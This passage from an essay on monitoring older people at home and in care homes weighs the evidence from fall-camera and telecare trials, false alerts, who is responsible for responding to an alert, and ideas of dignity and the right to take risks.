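Halving serious falls would be a substantial benefit, and it is plausible that cameras do this, because they gave staff information they could use to prevent the next fall. But everyone knew who had a camera, and Sawadogo and colleagues suspect that staff who distrusted the system recorded falls more carefully among residents without one, which would exaggerate the benefit. In an earlier survey, 76 per cent of staff said they wouldn't buy such a system for a relative, which the researchers attribute to false alarms.

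The figures raise two further doubts. The difference in falls was largest in the morning and afternoon, when the cameras were off. The camera group had 47 falls in those hours and the other group had 90, compared with 58 and 76 at night. Better care plans could explain this, but so could uneven recording. Also, 31 residents in the camera group died, left or otherwise dropped out, compared with 18 in the other group, and the published rates still count them all. If the recorded falls all happened to residents who completed the year, as seems likely, about 29 per cent of those with cameras had a serious fall, compared with about 40 per cent of those without. That gap could be due to chance. The trial is weak evidence for putting cameras in every bedroom, though it does justify running a larger trial.

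*Digital Healthcare Approaches for Fall Detection and Prediction in Older Adults* (Lee, Lee and Lee, 2025) reviews systems in hospitals and long-term care and describes their effectiveness as still uncertain.

### A Canadian system that sends a nurse

Newer companies hope to prevent emergencies by predicting them. Congdon's 2026 article in the medical journal JMIR, *Can Intelligent Monitoring Help Older Adults Live Safely at Home Longer?*, describes Comprehensive Healthcare at Home (CHAH), a Canadian system with optical sensors around the home and a pad on the mattress. It alerts relatives and medical staff to falls and to hazards such as a stove left on. Its AI also looks for changes in the resident's habits that could mean a higher risk of falls or infections.

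The company is testing a bathroom sensor that counts toilet flushes. If someone uses the toilet more often and the mattress pad registers a slightly raised temperature, the company says it sends a nurse within an hour to test for a urinary tract infection. Antibiotics can arrive a couple of hours later. A trained person acts on each warning, which addresses a common weakness of monitoring. The system could also lead to unnecessary treatment, because many older people have bacteria in their urine without being ill.

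CHAH is working with researchers at McMaster University, but the benefits described in the article are claims by the company's founder, and the article reports no results for patients. Only a limited number of private customers use the system. One family was keen to use it but held back because their mother had dementia and couldn't consent.

### Whether something simpler would do

ATTILA tested fairly directly whether something less intrusive would do as well, since it compared many devices with a few basic ones. The full package wasn't clearly better at keeping people at home, so the trial gives little support to the claim that the extra devices are needed. Even so, some devices may be useful. Howard and colleagues suggest that basic ones like pendants and carbon monoxide detectors may prevent harm themselves, which would leave less for the extra devices to add.

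A daily check-in collects less information than most sensors. Fothergill, Latham and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Proactive Telecare System to Support Independence, Health, and Well-Being*, tried one in England. People pressed an "OK" button at an agreed time each day. If someone didn't press it, a worker phoned them, then their chosen contact and, if the danger seemed critical, the emergency services. Unlike a pendant, the system therefore still works when someone forgets to use it. But someone who falls just after pressing the button could wait almost a day for help. Participants found the system reassuring and liked controlling how much support they got. Only 13 of the 30 people in the eight-week trial were in the group that received the system first, which is far too few to show whether it prevents harm.

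For Ruth as she is now, a pendant and a morning call might well be enough. Someone who goes out at night and can't remember what a pendant is for would get much less from them, and may need an alert on the front door. Ruth's daughter would have to show that each sensor detects something simpler measures would miss.

### False alerts from empty homes

Guangzhou's meter scheme raises false alerts when people visit relatives, travel or spend a short time in hospital. The city's civil affairs bureau told 林 and 乐 that these alerts take up the time of the neighbourhood workers who check them.

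Besides improving its models, the bureau combines the checks with workers' regular welfare visits. It could wait longer before raising an alert, but that would delay help for someone who had collapsed. It could also ask residents to report their trips, but then old people would have to tell the government whenever they went away.

As with flags for cognitive decline, people may stop taking alerts seriously if most are false. Ruth's daughter might drive for two hours after the first alert, phone a neighbour after the second, and finish her dinner before responding to the fifth. If Ruth has really fallen that time, she will still be on the floor even though the system detected her fall.

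A lack of alerts can be just as misleading. If the battery in Ruth's hall sensor runs out, or she falls somewhere the sensors don't cover, her daughter may assume that all is well because no alert came. Without sensors, her daughter might have phoned, and in that case the monitoring would have left Ruth worse off than having none. A company can reduce this risk by sending a warning whenever a sensor stops reporting and by never writing "all is well" when it means "no alerts".

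### Whether sensors replace visits

False reassurance could also reduce visits. In *Cross-cultural perspectives on intelligent assistive technology in dementia care*, Israeli and German experts worried that families would visit less if they could see their relatives on a screen. In the research that *Understanding how, for whom and under what circumstances telecare can support independence* reviews, older people also feared losing face-to-face contact. Some people pressed their alarm buttons just to talk to someone. This suggests that they had too little company, but not that the alarm was the cause.

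There is little evidence that monitoring reduces visits. The man who visited his father less often after his father got a fall detector is only one case, and the experts were giving opinions, not counting visits. The Whole Systems Demonstrator offers some evidence against such a reduction, because both groups received home care in about 15 weeks of the year. But Steventon and colleagues counted the weeks in which someone received any care, not the hours, so their result wouldn't show whether carers stayed for less time. They also didn't count visits from family.

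Technology can also add contact. Isolated participants in the check-in trial said they felt less lonely because the service gave them someone to talk to. The effect on contact probably depends on whether people use the technology to decide when to make an extra visit or to justify cancelling the usual one. A council that installs sensors and cuts visits in the same budget should at least count the visits and ask residents what they have lost.

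### When the assistant records a stroke or abuse

Suppose that on a Monday morning, Ruth's kitchen speaker records her slurring her words. She may be having a stroke, and some treatments work only in the first few hours. If the assistant saved this for Sunday's summary, it would be too late for those treatments. If its maker has designed it to recognise such signs, it should speak to her at once. If she doesn't answer, or still sounds slurred, it should connect her to a trained person or the emergency services and also tell her daughter. This may sometimes bring an ambulance she doesn't need, but that is much less harmful than leaving a stroke untreated.

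Abuse needs a different response, because an automatic alert could go to the abuser. The recording may also be misleading, since shouting followed by a cry of pain might come from a television drama. Unless Ruth seems to be in immediate danger, a trained person should check the recording and find a way to speak to her alone. If she can decide for herself, her wishes should largely determine what happens next. The workers in the check-in service that Fothergill and colleagues studied are trained in safeguarding and domestic abuse, but the trial didn't test how well they handle abuse.

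If nobody acts, responsibility depends on what each party committed to do and what it knew. A company that markets its product only as a motion sensor hasn't failed Ruth just because an expert could later find signs of a stroke in the data. But if the company advertises alerts for "distress", it has taken on the job of sending them, and it can't excuse its silence by saying that the assistant only observes. If its software detects the stroke and the alert goes to an office that is unstaffed at night, the company is responsible for the delay.

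Responsibility is harder to assign when the alert reaches Ruth's daughter and she sleeps through it. She agreed to receive alerts, but no one can be on call every night for years. A service that relies on one relative to respond at night has a predictable flaw, and the company should tell families so and offer a second contact. If the alert goes to a home-care agency, the agency has less excuse for missing it because it is paid to respond.

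The sociologist 陈昫 told 林 and 乐 that installing the devices is only the basic condition, and that it also matters who responds to an alert and how. Before Ruth's system goes live, the company should state in writing which events it looks for, what hours someone is watching, whom it contacts and in what order, and what it does if nobody answers. A company worried about lawsuits might respond by promising to detect less. A narrower promise would often be an improvement, because Ruth's daughter would know when she still needed to phone.

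## Dignity and the right to take risks

Even if the company keeps its written promises and Ruth's system brings help within minutes of any fall, she may find it undignified that software counts her trips to the bathroom. Her daughter could reply that lying on the bathroom floor all night would be even less dignified. Both have a point, though they mean different things by dignity.

### What "dignity" means

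Dignity can mean the worth that everyone has equally and nobody can lose. It can mean the self-respect and identity of a particular person, with her own history, relationships and plans. It can also mean the respectful treatment that other people owe her.

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt calls equal worth *Menschenwürde*, German for "human dignity", and the personal kind "dignity of identity". He also distinguishes two kinds that people hold unequally. *Care of the older person and the value of human dignity*, an update he co-wrote with Pageau, Fiasse and others, calls these attributed dignities, such as a governor's, and dignities of excellence, such as an athlete's or a moral hero's.

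Monitoring mainly threatens dignity of identity, which people can lose when others humiliate them or treat them as objects. *Dignity in long-term care* (Kane and de Vries, 2016) reviewed 29 articles and found that this kind of dignity mattered most in residents' experiences. The people who use a camera may also act as if the person they watch had less worth than others, although a camera can't reduce that worth. Monitoring can also undermine the dignity that comes with rank, for instance if an assistant praises a retired judge in a summary for finishing her lunch.

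Losing dignity of identity usually hurts, but Pageau and colleagues argue that a person can lose it without feeling hurt. They imagine a man with Alzheimer's disease lying naked in full view on a nursing home ward. He doesn't understand the situation and feels no humiliation, yet his relatives can rightly say that he has lost his dignity. On this view, a bedroom camera could damage the dignity of a resident who has forgotten it is there.

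Edgar (2004), in *A response to Nordenfelt's 'Varieties of Dignity'*, questioned whether Nordenfelt could establish an objective standard of dignity. This matters because relatives may judge a person's dignity by their own feelings. Sharkey (2014), in *Robots and Human Dignity*, notes that a family might feel humiliated on behalf of a relative with dementia who plays with a robot pet. The naked man is a clear case because almost anyone would object, probably including the man himself before his illness. If the robot pet calms a woman who enjoys it, her pleasure should count for more than her family's embarrassment.

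### Dignity, privacy and autonomy

Suppose a carer and Ruth's daughter go through the Sunday summary in front of Ruth, discussing her nights as though she weren't there. Ruth has agreed that both may read it, so she loses no privacy, and nobody takes a decision away from her, but the two have still treated her disrespectfully. A British pensioners' organisation lists this behaviour as unacceptable in its 2012 Dignity Code, which Sharkey quotes.

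A person can lose privacy without losing much dignity. If the company emails one of Ruth's summaries to the wrong customer, a stranger learns that she slept well and went out three times. The company has breached her privacy, but a stranger briefly seeing such ordinary details hardly degrades her.

Suppose Ruth spends two weeks in a care home that serves dinner only at half past five, and she would rather eat at eight. She loses some autonomy, but nobody learns anything about her or insults her. Kane and de Vries cite a 2007 survey in which only one in three American nursing homes let residents set their own daily schedules. They link such losses of control to dignity of identity, and years of them probably do wear away self-respect, but two weeks of fixed dinner times matter much less.

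Some ethicists would drop the word "dignity". Sharkey describes a 2003 article in which Macklin argued that it means no more than respect for persons and their autonomy. Macklin could explain the conversation in front of Ruth as a lack of respect for persons, so part of this dispute is only about words. But respect for persons has to cover more than autonomy, since we owe respect even to the dead, as Berridge, Halpern and Levy (2019) point out in *Cameras on beds*. The people who use a camera therefore still owe respect to a woman who can no longer consent to it.

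### A person as an object of management

Critics also argue that constant observation reduces an older person to something to be managed. Software records what it can measure, such as steps, door openings and bathroom visits. The people responsible for her respond to these measurements, partly because others may blame them if they miss something. Gradually they start consulting the record instead of her, and they try to keep the numbers within limits and stop asking why she does things.

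Joseph (2025), in *Designing for Dignity*, similarly warns that AI may reduce older people to "data points" and turn their homes into "surveillance zones". This is a short opinion article with no new data, so it provides no evidence of how often this happens.

Joseph retells two cases from other sources and gives no figures for either. In a California pilot, false alarms from a fall detector repeatedly brought unannounced social service visits to an elderly woman, who felt watched and powerless. In a dementia care facility, staff came to rely more on software that detected agitation than on their own interactions with residents. The facility is the better example because staff had shifted their attention from the residents to the record.

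The objection to continuous observation is much stronger when the record replaces conversation, or when staff use it to control things that an adult would normally decide for herself. Observation alone can't be the whole problem, because intensive care nurses monitor every heartbeat and few people would call that degrading.

Berridge and colleagues found signs of such control in a 2016 survey of 273 people from American nursing homes and assisted living facilities. The survey was about cameras that families install in residents' rooms, but many respondents described advantages for the facility. One wrote that "we were able to monitor clients sneaking foods and sleep habits", where "sneaking" implies that someone other than the residents decides what they eat.

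Most respondents who listed disadvantages mentioned privacy (172 people), often together with dignity. The survey went out through industry newsletters and has no known response rate, so it is better evidence of the range of opinions than of how common each one is. It also didn't include residents. Berridge and colleagues cite other research in which staff reviewed videos of falls and then considered limiting residents' activities, including exercise. Those residents could have lost an activity they enjoyed because of one recorded fall.

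Sharkey thought that the various definitions of dignity were too unclear to use for judging care technology, so she turned to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which focuses on what a person is actually able to do and be. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, moving about freely, friendship and play, and holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires a minimum level of each. Monitoring could support someone's health and protect her from assault, but it could also humiliate her or reduce her contact with other people.

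The capabilities approach separates what people do from what they are able to do. In an example that Nussbaum takes from the economist Amartya Sen, a person who is fasting and a person who is starving both go without food, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat. A door sensor records only what people do, so it produces the same record for a woman who enjoys an evening at home and for one who stays in because her son will phone if she opens the door.

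Sharkey acknowledges that Nussbaum's list doesn't explicitly mention privacy and barely covers how humiliation feels. Nussbaum also resists trading one capability for another, which families often have to do. The paper is a philosophical analysis, mainly of robots, and reports no tests with older people. Its most useful contribution to decisions about monitoring is the idea of considering what Ruth could do as well as what she did.

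### Dignity of risk

Dignity of risk is the idea that being allowed to take ordinary risks is part of being treated as a person. Perske (1972) introduced it in *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the then-current term for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske ran an Omaha association for children with such disabilities and had visited services in Denmark and Sweden.

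Members of a youth club in Stockholm had to learn to find their own way to its clubroom in the city centre. After outings to unfamiliar districts, the leaders expected them to get home alone, asking strangers for directions if necessary. In a workshop in Örebro, a foreman taught deaf workers with intellectual disabilities to watch their lathes closely, because they couldn't hear when a machine was about to break.

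Perske argued that people need such risks to develop, and that removing every risk makes others think less of them. He warned of a "dehumanizing indignity in safety". But he asked only for a "fair and prudent share" of normal risks, suited to what each person could manage.

He was reporting what he saw on a study trip and gave no accident figures, so the paper can't show how much harm these freedoms caused. The argument about development also applies less well to dementia, because a woman with advancing dementia who gets lost probably won't learn the route, as a young man in Stockholm might. The argument about how others see people applies better. Kane and de Vries describe staff who thought residents should "obey" a care home's rules for their own safety, which is how adults speak of children. They also point out that some restrictions only save staff work, and dignity of risk is a strong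 argument against those.

An assistant that only observes may still influence whether people take risks, even though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. Ruth, an older woman, may climb a stepladder more confidently because she knows that someone will come if she falls. But if the assistant tells her daughter about every climb and her daughter phones to complain, Ruth may stop using the ladder.

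### Whose risk it is

Suppose Ruth falls one winter and her daughter wants her to wear a fall detector. Ruth understands that she could fall again and lie on the floor for hours, but she refuses because the device would make her feel like a patient. She has the capacity to decide this, so her refusal should stand. Many adults live alone without a detector, and she would bear most of the risk herself. Her daughter might have to arrange Ruth's care after a broken hip, but that doesn't entitle her to overrule Ruth.

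A woman with dementia who goes out in her nightdress at two on a freezing morning isn't taking a risk in Perske's sense. He wanted people to meet risk with courage, which requires some grasp of the danger. If she doesn't realise how cold it is or know the way home, letting her go does little for her dignity. Her family still shouldn't stop her afternoon walks if she manages those safely. At night, an alert to someone nearby who can walk with her or bring her home leaves her more freedom than a locked door. If nobody can reach her in time, she needs someone with her at night.

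Dignity of risk is a much weaker argument when the danger falls on other people. A man in a block of flats has twice left a pan burning, and the family upstairs never agreed to share that risk. His age alone would be a poor reason to monitor him, since everyone who cooks endangers their neighbours a little, but two fires are a good reason to act. His neighbours can reasonably insist on a smoke alarm and a cooker that switches itself off, but not on a camera in his kitchen, because the alarm and cooker would reduce the danger without recording what he does all day.

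### When monitoring protects dignity

Monitoring may also protect dignity by helping someone stay at home. Sharkey imagines a robot that follows a person with mild dementia outside at night, alerts carers, or even prevents the person from leaving. Such a robot would restrict the person's freedom, but life in a care home might restrict it more. If Ruth would otherwise have to give up her kitchen, her neighbours and her choice of dinner time, a few sensors could be a much smaller loss. This argument depends on the sensors helping her stay at home, and trials haven't clearly shown that they do.

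Cameras can also replace intrusive checks at night. *Välfärdsteknikens påverkan på kvalitet och resurseffektivitet* (2025), a study by Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare (Socialstyrelsen), examined three municipalities that replaced some night-time home visits with digital supervision. Some people slept better, felt more independent and thought the technology protected their personal integrity better than a visit. Others could feel less safe or more intruded upon, and fewer visits could leave people lonelier. The agency recommends letting each person choose between the technology and a visit.

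Swedish cities differ on whether night cameras are optional. Gothenburg's is, according to WHO's *New service*. It operates only at times the person has chosen, and is otherwise locked and switched off. In Linköping, councillors decided in 2021 that night supervision would be by camera unless the municipality judges a camera unworkable. Linköping Municipality's *Information material, Visual digital supervision using a security camera within home-care services* gives undisturbed sleep, older people's integrity and less travel for staff as reasons. Those are good reasons to offer a camera, but they don't justify imposing one on someone it would keep awake.

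A camera that reassures one person could frighten another because of past experience. Technology and Society's *Who Gets Left Behind?* (2026), a commentary, notes that many older immigrants in North America come from countries whose governments used surveillance to control people. The safety evidence is also inconclusive. *Nocturnal digital surveillance in aged populations and its effects on health* (Richardson, Ehn and colleagues, 2021) found only five studies, all of low quality, and no difference in accidents or injuries. The person's own preference should therefore carry a lot of weight.

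The case for cameras is strongest when they expose abuse. Sharkey describes Maria Worroll, a British care home resident with Alzheimer's disease and arthritis, whose daughter hid a camera in her room. The footage, which the BBC broadcast in 2012, showed carers washing her without speaking to her, moving her roughly and slapping her. The camera intruded on her privacy, but the carers damaged her dignity far more. Berridge and colleagues reject the idea that surveillance is more dehumanising than abuse. They found almost no research on how well cameras in residents' rooms prevent or detect abuse.

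### Three arrangements compared

Suppose a care home puts radar in a resident's bathroom to detect falls. Many older people dislike any monitoring there, but the alternative may be a carer standing at the open door while the resident uses the toilet. The effect on her dignity depends on what the radar reports. It probably protects her dignity better than the carer would if it alerts staff only when she seems to be on the floor, but not if it also logs each visit and staff discuss how long she took.

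A woman with dementia has unexplained bruises, so her family puts a camera in her bedroom. It will record her undressed, and she can't say whether she minds. The bruises justify this for a few weeks if only the one or two people investigating them can watch the footage. The camera should come down once the investigation has found the cause, because there is no longer a specific suspicion to justify it. Berridge and colleagues expect camera use to spread from families who suspect harm to facilities that monitor routinely, which would expose every resident in this way without any particular reason.

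An abuser may wait until the camera has gone, which is a real danger, especially for someone who can't report what happens to her. New bruises would justify putting it back, and an abuser who knows this may be deterred or more careful in the meantime. A permanent camera might catch more abuse, but it would also record years of washing and dressing, so the family should try closer supervision of the carers first.

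Finally, suppose a company sends a son a daily report of how often his mother uses the toilet. She can make her own decisions and has never discussed the subject with him. This seems the hardest of these arrangements to defend, though it may look like the mildest because the report contains no pictures. Every morning her son learns something intimate that he can do nothing useful with, except perhaps phone to ask her about it.

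Whether an assistant should share how often an older woman uses the toilet depends on whether the recipient needs the information to help her. A nurse treating her bladder problem might need a two-week count, and could ask her for it. A son who helps her to the toilet at night might need to know if she starts going more often, though he would probably notice without a report. If she wants her son to have the figures anyway, she can give them to him.
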